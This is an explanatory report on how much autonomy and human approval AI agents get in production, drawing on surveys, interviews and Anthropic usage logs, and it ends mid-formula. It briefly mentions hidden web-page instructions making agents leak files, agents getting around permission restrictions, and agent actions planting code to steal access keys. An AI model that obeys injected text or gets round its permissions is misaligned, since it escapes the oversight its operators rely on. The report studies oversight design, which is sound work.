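# Autonomous and human-approved AI agents in production: the evidence compared

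## Narrow agents with human approval and broad agents without it

An LLM agent is a large language model (a program trained to produce text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) that pursues a task by calling tools repeatedly, using each result to choose its next step. A tool is any function the model can call, such as reading a file, searching the web, running a command or issuing a refund. Many organisations now have agents in production, meaning that they do real work with real users or systems rather than run in a benchmark or demonstration. Each organisation must decide how much the agent may access or change and which of its actions a person must approve.

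Much of the argument about those choices is between two designs. A narrow human-approved agent has a small scope, and a person must accept its consequential actions or outputs before they take effect. A broad autonomous agent has a wide scope and takes consequential steps without a person accepting each one.

CNIL, the French data protection authority, points out in *Agentic AI* (2026) that no definition of "agent" is universally accepted and that an OECD report from February 2026 lists around ten. The definition above is fairly ordinary and leaves out chatbots that only answer questions.

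### One run, step by step

A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a file or send a payment. A second piece of software, the harness, runs the tool calls that the model outputs and enforces limits on them. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* summarizes this as "agent = model + harness".

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes a run of Codex, the company's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

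1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains the user's request, a list of the available tools, the folders that the agent may write to and the rules on when to ask for permission.
2. The model returns a request for a tool call, in this case a command that prints the README.
3. The harness runs the command on the user's machine and adds the printed text to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which now has the file's contents to work from. The model may request another command, such as an edit, and the cycle repeats.
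5. Eventually the model returns an ordinary message reporting that the diagram is in place. With no further tool call to run, the harness hands control back to the user.

A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The agent makes edits during the loop, so a person who reads only the closing message learns about them afterward. Anyone who wants to approve or reject a call needs the harness to stop after the model proposes it and before running it.

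A company can write "never submit expenses without confirmation" into an agent's prompt, but programming the harness to hold every submission until someone clicks a button is a stronger safeguard. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends programming the stop into the harness where possible, because a model may lose track of an instruction in its prompt and an attacker may get around it.

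Some systems sold as agents do not choose their own steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of model and tool calls in advance, from agents, in which the model directs the sequence. For example, a program is a workflow if it has a model draft an outline, checks the outline against set criteria and then has the model write the document. Workflows are more predictable. Agents suit problems where nobody can list the steps beforehand, but they cost more to run and their errors can compound from one step to the next. According to IMDA, most company systems are hybrids that give the model some discretion within fixed rules. This complicates the comparison, since a narrow agent often follows a written procedure too, and its reliability may owe more to the procedure than to the person who approves the result.

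### Scope and approval are separate choices

An agent's scope is the range of tasks, tools and systems it is allowed to work with. Approval means a person has to accept what the agent does. Comparing narrow agents that need approval with broad agents that don't changes both scope and approval at once.

The range of things an agent can do is separate from how independently it works. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. Another agent might have many tools but stop often to ask for feedback. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also treats generality and autonomy as different dimensions. Coding products have separate controls for the two. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code,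 permission modes determine whether the agent asks before an action, while a sandbox (a sealed-off area of the machine) limits what the action can reach once it runs.

Although most deployed agents are tightly bounded, all four combinations exist:

- Narrow scope, with approval. Bank of Singapore has a system that reads tax filings, dividend statements and similar papers and drafts a memo on where a client's wealth came from. The agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and human reviewers validate and approve the memo.
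- Narrow scope, without approval. Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom, can look up an order, check the return window against the shop's policy and issue the refund through a payment service, with no human agent involved.
- Wide scope, with approval. Tencent's CodeBuddy can plan, write, test and deploy code, with access to files, terminal commands and outside services. By default it reads files freely but needs a person's approval to edit one, run a shell command or make a network request.
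- Wide scope, without approval. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people operate through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. It compiles research, handles customer enquiries and debugs code. It launched with few security controls and permissive defaults, and IMDA advises organisations not to give a single such agent unrestricted access.

Refunds show most clearly that an agent's scope is separate from whether it needs human approval. DeepL sells an agent that does roughly the same job as Fin. It finds the customer's subscription, checks eligibility against company policy and calculates the refund. The team using it can have it pause for a person's approval before it goes ahead, without changing the scope of its work.

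If OpenClaw caused more problems than the Bank of Singapore system, that alone would not show whether its broader scope or its lack of human approval was the cause. To find out, researchers would have to vary one while holding the other fixed.

Both choices also come in degrees. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, grade what an agent can do, from conversation only, through a fixed set of tools, to running arbitrary code. They separately grade human involvement, from agents that always consult the user to agents that never do. The idea of such a scale is old, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for controlling undersea machines. Feng and colleagues use five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The observer can only read the logs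 and press an emergency off-switch. Few products described as autonomous restrict the user that much, since the user can usually interrupt or redirect the agent. A broad autonomous agent in the sense used above may well have a person watching it.

### What a person approves, and when

"Human approval" covers at least three different arrangements.

Under action approval, a person accepts or refuses a single tool call before it runs. Claude Code's Manual mode works this way for most edits, shell commands and network requests. An approval can also cover later calls. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project, so an "approved" command may be one that somebody accepted weeks ago in a different context.

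Under plan approval, a person accepts, edits or refuses the agent's proposed plan before work starts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* presents this as an answer to tasks that need dozens of actions, where users stop paying attention to repeated approval prompts. When users accept a plan in Claude Code, they also choose whether to approve each later edit or let the agent carry on. The agent can still execute a step badly even if the plan is sensible.

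Under output approval, a person accepts or rejects finished work before it takes effect. In software, this is usually done through a pull request, a proposed code change that maintainers merge into a project or close. A team at Adobe that maintains pricing pages runs its coding agent without routine approval prompts, and its engineers then review the finished pull requests. That agent could fairly be called either unsupervised or human-approved. Output approval protects only against actions that wait for the review. If the agent deletes a database record or emails a customer while working, the reviewer finds out afterwards, if at all.

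An automated action check replaces the human approver with software, often a second model. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reviews actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the user's request or seem to stem from hostile text the agent has read. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that this mode would be the default for individual and team plans from August 2026. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Agents with such a check and agents with no check at all both act without human approval, but grouping them together would blur the comparison.

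Two more terms describe how well a reviewer does the job. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when people have to approve many mostly harmless actions. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong actions that a reviewer stops:

catch rate = harmful actions stopped ÷ harmful actions presented

The catch rate, the share of harmful requests that a reviewer refuses, differs from the refusal rate, the share of all requests refused. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and refuses 50, including 4 of the harmful ones. The refusal rate is 5% and the catch rate is 40%, and the reviewer has also refused 46 harmless requests. IMDA suggests that organisations track how often reviewers override the agent, because a low rate may signal rubber-stamping. But the rate will also be low if the agent seldom errs. To tell the two apart, an organisation needs to know which requests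 were harmful, for instance by planting some harmful ones.

### What a fair comparison has to measure

Five outcomes matter, and an arrangement can do well on one while doing badly on another.

- Completion: did the agent finish the task, and how much help did it need? Feng and colleagues propose adding human involvement a little at a time and recording the least that gets the agent past a set success rate.
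- Quality: is the finished work any good? Code can pass its tests and still be a poor fit for the project.
- Time and cost, including review. An agent that takes ten minutes and then waits overnight for a signature has taken a night. The reviewer's hours count as a cost, and so does repair work after a bad action that nobody reviewed.
- Harm. Realised harm is a consequence that a real party suffered. A demonstrated weakness, such as a researcher showing that a hidden instruction in a web page could make an agent leak files, is evidence of risk, and it belongs in a separate column.
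- Recoverability: can someone undo the damage, and at what price? An agent that books a meeting on the wrong day can move it. An email to an outside party stays sent.

Comparisons of the two arrangements need to consider both how much harm an error does and whether it can be reversed. Ten errors that can be undone with a click may matter less than one payment to the wrong account, so counting errors alone can make the worse arrangement look better.

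### Why raw comparisons mislead

A selection effect is a difference between groups caused by how cases entered them, not by the thing being compared. It is almost unavoidable here, because people give independence to the agents and tasks they already trust.

The automation company Dayos deliberately matches its agent's autonomy to the risk of the task. Before it put the agent on its internal IT tickets, it scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether human review was realistic. For about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, the agent works without an engineer, though the employee who filed the ticket confirms the fix. For another 30%, such as faulty connections between systems, an engineer must sign off. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

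Requiring engineers to approve connection repairs and not password resets seems sensible for an IT desk, but it ruins the comparison between work done with and without approval. Suppose, using invented error rates, that the agent gets 1% of resets and 10% of repairs wrong, and the engineers catch half of the bad repairs. Then 5% of the proposed repairs go through with an error, compared with 1% of the resets, so the approved work looks five times worse even though approval halved its errors.

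Companies may also relax approval as they come to trust an agent. At the blockchain company Stability Solutions, employees vet outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent, and the company expects to drop that control as the agent improves. If other companies do the same, the agents running without approval will mostly be ones that had already behaved well with it. The opposite bias is also possible, because users who switch off approval out of annoyance with the prompts may be careless in other respects. The drug company MSD reserves its strictest reviews and technical controls for the agents with the most agency, so a clean record for broad agents could reflect those extra controls. The best remedy is to assign the same tasks at random to both arrangements. If that isn't possible, researchers can at least compare similar tasks.

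The other problem is that the total number of agent runs or deployments is missing, so a count of failures gives no failure rate. If broad autonomous agents had 20 known incidents in two million runs and narrow approved agents had 5 in a hundred thousand, the broad agents would have more incidents but a lower rate, at 1 per 100,000 runs compared with 5. The incident count is also unreliable. Usually nobody files an incident report when a reviewer refuses a destructive command, and an agent that runs for a year without problems rarely makes the news.

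Even when the denominator is known, failures can be counted per run, per tool call or per completed task. An agent that makes three hundred tool calls in a run has more chances to go wrong than one that makes three, so it will tend to look worse per run and better per call. Failures per completed task is probably closest to what an organisation cares about, provided the tasks are of similar size.

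## What organisations report in surveys and interviews

The simplest way to find out how organisations limit their agents is to ask the people who build and run them. They know things outsiders can't observe, such as why a team took away an agent's write access. They are less able to say whether one arrangement works better than another, because few have run the same agent under both.

The most detailed survey and interview data so far are in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues at Berkeley, IBM Research and elsewhere. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 valid responses to an online survey of people who build agents. Their main results use only the 86 responses that described a system in production or in a pilot. All 47 survey questions were optional, so most of the percentages are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

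### How long deployed agents work before a person steps in

Sixty respondents said how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. Of these, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. A step is roughly one pass through the agent's loop, and coding agents can run for many more steps than this.

The 68% is based on only 60 answers, which would give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way even in a random sample. This sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through social media, a Berkeley summit, an online course and a meetup on agents in production. They expect respondents to skew towards their own professional networks, and they offer the results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

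It is also somewhat unclear what the question measures. Users might intervene to approve an action, but also to answer a question or correct a misunderstanding. A count of steps also does not distinguish an agent that reads four documents from one that issues a refund in four steps, since both fall in the "fewer than five" group. The answers are decent evidence that people are in frequent contact with deployed agents, but weaker evidence that people approve the agents' actions.

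In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, the agent followed a workflow that the team had laid out in advance. For example, one system handles insurance approvals for medical treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The model decides how to complete each step, but it can't change the order or the goal. Some of the other workflows had more than 20 steps. According to Pan and colleagues, teams were mostly adapting existing business processes, which already had an order.

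Only one of the 20 agents could explore without such constraints. It migrates code to newer versions of Spark, a system for processing large datasets. It writes and tests its changes in a sandbox that mirrors the live system, and its code enters the real codebase only after passing software checks. Although it was the freest agent in the interviews, it is far from a broad autonomous agent, because it has one job and can't change anything outside the sandbox until it has finished.

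### Why the teams limit their agents

When 29 survey respondents ranked their challenges, 38% put core technical performance first, a category that includes reliability, robustness and the ability to scale. Compliance and user trust came first for 17%, and transparency and governance for 3%. If those answers are typical, teams restrict their agents mainly because the agents make mistakes, and less because of legal or regulatory concerns.

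Seven of the interviewed teams lacked tests that covered the agent's whole job, so they relied on expert reviewers while they built test sets from scratch. Five found that errors increased as tasks became more complex, especially when the agent had to combine different kinds of data. In five cases, older company systems with their own security and compliance rules limited what the agent could do.

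Teams have more reason to require human review when an agent's mistakes take longer to show up. A coding agent can compile its code and run the tests, so it can detect within minutes that something is broken. With an agent that handles insurance approvals, nobody may notice a mistake until a patient's approval is late or somebody loses money, which gives the team a reason to have a nurse read the output first.

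The delay from human review also matters less for these teams because their users aren't in a hurry. Of 53 respondents, 66% could tolerate waiting minutes or longer for a response. Fifteen of the 20 systems covered in the interviews can work in the background, and some process requests hourly or overnight. Interviewees said that an agent taking five minutes was still more than ten times faster than giving the task to a colleague. The exceptions include voice agents, which have to keep up with human conversation, so having a supervisor approve each action would be impractical.

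Pan and colleagues counted the technical restrictions that interviewed teams used for security:

- Six teams gave the agent read-only access. One such agent diagnoses outages, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and human engineers carry out the repair.
- Three teams ran the agent in a sandbox or simulated environment, away from live systems.
- One team built wrapper interfaces, a layer of simplified functions around its production tools. The agent can call those functions but has no direct access to the tools behind them.
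- One team gave the agent the same permissions as the person using it. This team reported that agents could still get around the restrictions when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

Teams also consider the risk of errors when choosing their users. About 52% of the surveyed systems serve the organisation's own employees, and 40% serve outside customers. Interviewees said they deploy internally first because mistakes there do less harm and an expert is usually available to fix them.

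Most of these measures restrict the agent's scope, and they work even when nobody is paying attention. Read-only access also imposes about the strictest form of human approval, because the agent's recommendations take effect only if a person carries them out. A good safety record for read-only agents could therefore reflect either the lack of write access or the engineers' review of the plans.

### Whether the limits make agents work better

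In their plain-language summary of *Measuring Agents in Production* for the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, the researchers state that "the best agents are deliberately simple". This goes further than their evidence, because they studied agents that had reached production or a pilot and did not measure whether the simpler ones performed better.

Deployed agents are mostly simple. This may well be because teams try all sorts of designs and keep the simple ones, which work better. But the same pattern would appear if managers refused to deploy ambitious agents without ever finding out how they would perform. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what happened to the agents that were never deployed, and the main results don't include them.

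When Pan and colleagues include prototypes and research systems (89 answers in all), agents take more steps before a person intervenes. The researchers interpret this as teams reducing autonomy on the way to production. However, they surveyed each respondent once and did not follow any system from prototype to deployment. People who build research prototypes may just be working on different problems, with no customers to worry about.

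Of 31 respondents, 74% evaluate their agents with human reviewers, 52% use a second model as a judge and 42% use fixed rules. The paper's abstract describes the 74% as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could pick several methods, and the question did not establish which one they relied on most. Evaluation also includes work done before launch, such as writing test questions with experts, so the 74% does not measure how many deployed agents have their output approved by a person.

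In two of the interviewed cases, people check only part of the agent's output. A model scores its confidence in each response. Low-confidence responses go to an expert, and the team also checks a random sample of the high-confidence ones. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time if the scores are reliable, but it concentrates the hard cases in the human-approved work, as Dayos does with its IT tickets.

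In the survey, 39% of respondents had compared their agent with a non-agent baseline, such as existing software or a person doing the job. Another 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed, sometimes because the agent had replaced a mixture of software, documents and human procedures. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no formal benchmark and relied on methods such as user feedback and A/B tests. Of the respondents who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred the agent.

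Even these comparisons are between having an agent and not having one. To learn whether limits help, a team would have to run, say, the insurance agent on the same claims with and without its fixed sequence. The study does establish that many practitioners limit their agents on purpose and believe that reliability depends on it. Their belief deserves some weight because they have seen their own agents fail, but few of them seem to have tested it this way.

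The findings are also becoming dated. Ten of the 20 teams named models such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, which much more capable models have since replaced. A ten-step limit that made sense for a model from mid-2025 may now be stricter than necessary.

### What practitioners told the OECD in 2026

*Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) summarises interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries, held for an OECD working paper, *Agentic AI in organisations*. The organisations included developers of frontier models, companies that deploy agents, public bodies and universities. Their uses of agents ranged from finding security flaws in code to sorting a government department's mail.

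None of the 25 organisations reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. However, a single blocked tool or required sign-off is enough to make autonomy restricted. The finding therefore does not show how many organisations come close to unrestricted autonomy, for example by letting an agent work across most of their systems without approving its individual actions.

The interviews are more informative about where organisations use agents. Organisations tend to deploy them for fairly structured tasks where someone can validate the outcome and where errors do little harm or can be reversed. Many also set checkpoints in advance. The agent works alone until it reaches one, then waits for a person to review or approve its work. By then, it can have made a great many tool calls that no one approved individually.

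These findings broadly match those of Pan and colleagues, although Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama had a more ambitious kind of system in mind. Their OECD working paper describes agentic AI as several coordinated agents pursuing complex goals over long periods, which is far more than taking five steps and then asking the user a question. Both groups found bounded deployment, which is mild evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to simple agents or to one group's contacts. The evidence is only mild because both relied on organisations describing their own systems, and few would tell an international body that they had been careless. Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama call their paper an illustrative snapshot.

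If organisations deploy agents mainly where mistakes do little damage, a low rate of serious harm today would be weak evidence that the same agents are safe to use where mistakes could be serious.

### VentureBeat's monthly surveys

Interviews rarely show change over time because researchers seldom repeat them. VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed companies about agent testing in three successive months of 2026. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a shift towards human approval between July and August. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 75% in July either let some production changes go live on automated test results alone or were building towards that within a year. By August that share had fallen to 56%, and the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future had risen from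 20% to 42%.

The June results are in VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026). Renascence, a consultancy, gives further figures for July in its news digest *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026).

| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Allow some unreviewed production changes, or are building towards it | 66% | 75% | 56% |
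| Expect to keep human approval | no figure | 20% | 42% |
| Had an agent or model feature pass testing and then fail customers | 50% | 49% | 61% |

The August percentages on approval leave out the 16% of respondents whose organisations have no autonomous agents. It is unclear whether the June figures do the same, so the 66% may not be strictly comparable with the other two.

The headline figure also combines what companies do with what they plan. In August, 32% of organisations with deployed agents let some changes through without human review, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were working towards this. In June the figures were 34% and 33%. Current practice seems to have changed little over the summer, and most of the decline was in plans. This holds even if the June figures include organisations without agents, in which case the comparable August figures are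 27% and 20%.

Plumb considers whether the shift between July and August came from a change in the mix of respondents rather than a change in opinion. People with the final say on AI purchases made up 44% of the July sample and 53% of the August one. But in July they were keener on unreviewed changes than other respondents, so their larger share in August should have raised the overall figure for unreviewed changes slightly. Among these decision-makers alone, the figure fell from 88% to 61%. Plumb also reports that the rise from 20% to 42% was statistically significant.

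The drop from 75% to 56% may still partly reflect a change in who answered. Each month's respondents were a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members, and a significance test can't correct for self-selection. In the same surveys, use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools apparently rose from 31% to 59% in a single month, and companies rarely adopt testing software that fast. It seems more likely that the August respondents differed from the July ones in some way that job titles don't capture.

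Spending plans barely changed either. In July, 31% of respondents named human review workflows as the reliability investment that would grow most over the next year, and in August 30% did. If twice as many organisations had really decided to keep people in the process, one might expect that share to rise. The surveys are fairly good evidence that many companies were reluctant to drop human approval in August 2026, but weak evidence that they had become much more reluctant since July.

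The surveys asked whether a change can go live on automated evaluation alone, so they concern output approval and its automated replacement. A company could require a person to approve every release and still let the released agent answer customers without review. It is also unclear what kind of change respondents had in mind. The June write-up refers to changes to agents, meaning new versions of the agent itself, whereas Plumb describes agents deploying code or system changes.

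#### Agents that passed their tests and then failed

In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before deployment reported that within the past year at least one agent or model feature had passed internal testing and then caused a failure that customers noticed. The figure was about 50% in the two earlier months. Some of the rise may come from the August figure excluding organisations that don't run such tests.

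The result is a strong reason not to rely on automated tests as the only check before release. Respondents seem to agree. In June only 5% said they fully trusted automated evaluation, and the most common complaint was that test results matched real-world outcomes poorly. But the 61% is not a failure rate for agents deployed without approval, because a person may have signed off on many of those releases after the tests passed. A reviewer who trusted the test results would have let the same faults through.

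Nor does it reveal how often releases fail, because a company counts the same whether it had one failure in five releases or one in five hundred. Suppose each release that passes testing has a 1% chance of failing a customer. A company that ships 10 releases a year then has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

With 100 releases a year, the chance is about 63%. So even quite reliable testing could produce a figure like VentureBeat's if companies release often.

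This may also explain Renascence's odd headline finding that 85% of companies that had suffered such a failure in July were moving to remove human review. The gap isn't enormous, since the share among all organisations deploying agents that month was 75%. Companies that ship many agent releases will have more failures and also more reason to automate the approval of releases, which would produce the same result. Renascence attributes the finding to misplaced confidence, with companies responding to failures by cutting the people who might catch the next one, and this may be true of some.

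### Larger surveys, and who answers them

Larger surveys exist, but they cover approval less. Temporal's *State of Development 2026* (2026) covers 554 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and UK. Temporal sells software that helps long-running programs, including agents, recover from failures. It hired the survey company Qualtrics to question 650 people in April and May 2026 and discarded the responses it considered low quality. Everyone in the sample was already using agents, so the survey excludes people who had tried them and given up.

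In that survey, 85.5% of respondents trusted or somewhat trusted their agents' outputs, and 41.1% ran into issues at least once a day. Both can be true because the median respondent ran five agents, and someone running that many will see something go wrong fairly often. People who "somewhat trust" an agent may also still read every line it writes, so stated trust is a poor guide to how much people check when comparing approved and unapproved agents.

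A bigger sample doesn't make a survey representative, and Temporal's respondents were no more a random sample than VentureBeat's. A random-sample survey of organisations that run agents still seems to be missing. What exists instead is a set of industry surveys with very different headline numbers:

- Fortune (2025) reported on a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, sponsored by the automation company Workato and by Amazon Web Services. Only 6% fully trusted agents with core business processes. Another 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or noncore uses.
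- In a survey by the IT-monitoring company Riverbed, 90% planned to pursue autonomous IT operations but 77% required human approval, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026).
- PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reported that every wholesale firm surveyed, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look things up but not carry anything out.

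The surveys conflict less than they seem to because they ask about different things. PYMNTS measured scope, and its firms resemble the six read-only teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed. Riverbed's 77% refers to a requirement for approval, which can have exceptions. A company that generally requires approval but exempts a few low-risk changes could truthfully place itself both in Riverbed's 77% and in the 32% in VentureBeat's August survey that already let some changes through unreviewed. The surveys also cover different industries, and a technology site's readers are probably further along than construction firms.

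Survey results also depend on who answers within a company. Kobie (2026), in *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations*, reported that respondents with technical skills were the most pessimistic about autonomous AI. In VentureBeat's July and August surveys, people with final authority over AI purchases were more favourable to unreviewed changes than respondents overall. A survey of executives will therefore probably find more support for autonomy than a survey of the engineers who would have to fix the agents' mistakes, even if both groups work at the same companies and describe the same agents.

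## What usage logs show about the independence people grant

Companies that sell agents can see in their logs how much freedom customers give the agents. The most detailed published analysis is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. Logs avoid one weakness of surveys, in which an executive may describe a policy that the engineers ignore. But the study covers only Anthropic's customers, and its strongest findings come from Claude Code, which people use overwhelmingly for programming.

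The researchers used records from Claude Code and from the public API, through which other companies build Claude into their own software. In Claude Code they could follow whole sessions, and some of their analyses use a sample of 500,000 sessions. In the API data they could not reliably tell which requests belonged to the same run, so they took a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls and judged each one from its context.

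Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' conversations, so they used a Claude model to estimate how complex each task was, how risky each action was and whether a person was involved. When they checked its work against internal data, its findings of no human involvement were nearly always correct, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. An agent that moderates users' messages, for example, handles human text without any human directing it.

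### How long Claude Code works at a stretch

The study's main measure of independence is the length of a turn, the time from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled within about a month and the new users brought different work.

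Nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable too, so the increase describes a very small part of the product's use.

Logs that Anthropic didn't collect show a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who opted to publish them. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. These developers are early adopters and probably keener on agents than most developers.

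Turn length is a rough measure of independence because a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn, and a user may watch the screen throughout a forty-minute turn.

### Why experienced users interrupt more

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval, in which the agent runs without manual approval, in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

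People who approve fewer commands also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how users supervise as they gain experience. A new user who approves each command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when it goes wrong.

This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may bring harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. The figures also cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users of an agent may have wanted to give it more independence from the start, while people with bad experiences may have given up long before. Because both figures are averages, the users who auto-approve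 everything may not be the ones who interrupt.

Users sometimes interrupt Claude for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7% came from users who had already got enough help. Users also cannot interrupt in time to stop a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second.

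In the *SWE-chat* data, most supervision happened after the agent had stopped. Users interrupted 4.5% of Claude Code's turns, but responded to about 46% with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. These responses came too late to prevent any harm done during the turn.

The two studies disagree about how often Claude Code stops to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that it does so more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found clarifying questions in about 3% of turns, which is less often than users interrupted. The results may differ because the users were different or because each group defined a question differently. The disagreement matters because Anthropic treats these questions as an important kind of oversight, which is less reassuring if they are rare.

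### Permission settings in mid-2026

Later figures on users' settings suggest that many people remove permission prompts beyond a single safe project. The February study left this unclear, since users may have deliberately chosen auto-approval for just one such project. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow-rule for Bash, the program that runs typed commands. An allow-rule lets Claude Code run matching commands without asking. The share of users with one was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

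Some of these rules allow more than they appear to. A rule that allows Python lets the agent run any Python program it writes, including one that deletes files. Anthropic counts 43% with rules of this kind and another 5% who allow any shell command. If both figures are shares of all active users, as seems likely, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows almost any action.

A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns off permission checks, and 62% of users had at least once used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a fairly small number of heavy users could account for much of it.

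These settings don't necessarily reflect trust in the agent. The payroll company Gusto adopted Claude Code's auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. The settings file looks the same whether someone turned off the prompts out of irritation or after watching the agent succeed many times.

Anthropic published the figures to justify making its automated check the default in place of manual approval, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval was already declining. The figures are still useful because they are counts of settings rather than opinions, but they predate the new default.

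### Risky and irreversible actions

The API sample covers a wider range of agents, though software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

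The 73% probably overstates the human involvement visible to the model, because the model tended to count people who weren't there. But the figure would also miss customers who review the agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't observe. Being involved is much weaker than approving the action, since a person who typed the original request and then left might count as involved.

People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, people approve the smallest share of steps in long runs, where it is hardest to work out afterwards what the agent did.

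The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample, most of which may have been sensible emails. Sampling by tool call gives the most weight to agents that make the most calls, such as coding agents that edit files repeatedly, so the share of agents that ever do something irreversible could be far above 0.8%.

The model scored the risk of each call from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm), and the researchers averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Most averages were low. Automated cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2, deploying fixes to live web applications 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records 4.4. The highest-scoring example in the published list, at 6.0, was planting hidden code to steal access keys, though Anthropic believes that many such cases were security tests. Anthropic uses the scores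 to compare actions and puts little weight on their absolute values.

Few groups combined high risk with high independence. But the analysis leaves out groups with too few customers, so it would miss an unusual and dangerous deployment at a single company. The headline percentages also don't show whether a person was involved in the irreversible actions in particular, which is the most important information for comparing approved and unapproved agents.

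### Whether models could handle more independence

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. One argument is that the longest turns grew smoothly, without jumping when new models came out. If users gave the same model longer jobs as they got used to it, they had probably been giving it less than it could manage. But this inference holds only if the longer jobs went well, which turn length doesn't measure. The mix of users and tasks was also changing, which could explain some of the growth.

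The second argument is based on how Anthropic's own staff use Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is better evidence because it includes a measure of success, although a Claude model did the grading. The same results would also appear if models improved and people reduced their supervision to match, with no unused capacity at any point.

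Anthropic also compares its logs with tests by METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI models can complete. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person nearly five hours, whereas the 99.9th-percentile turn in Anthropic's logs at the time lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the figures aren't directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, and an agent might do the same work in a 20-minute turn, so the gap is weak evidence of unused capacity.

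Even with matching units, benchmarks leave out the cost of errors. When an agent fails a test task, the researchers record a failure and move on. In real use someone has to notice the failure, undo any damage and do the job again. Suppose a job takes a person T hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, checking its work takes c hours and repairing the damage from a failure takes r hours. If the person does the job themselves whenever the agent fails, the expected time is:

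c + (1 − p)(T + r)

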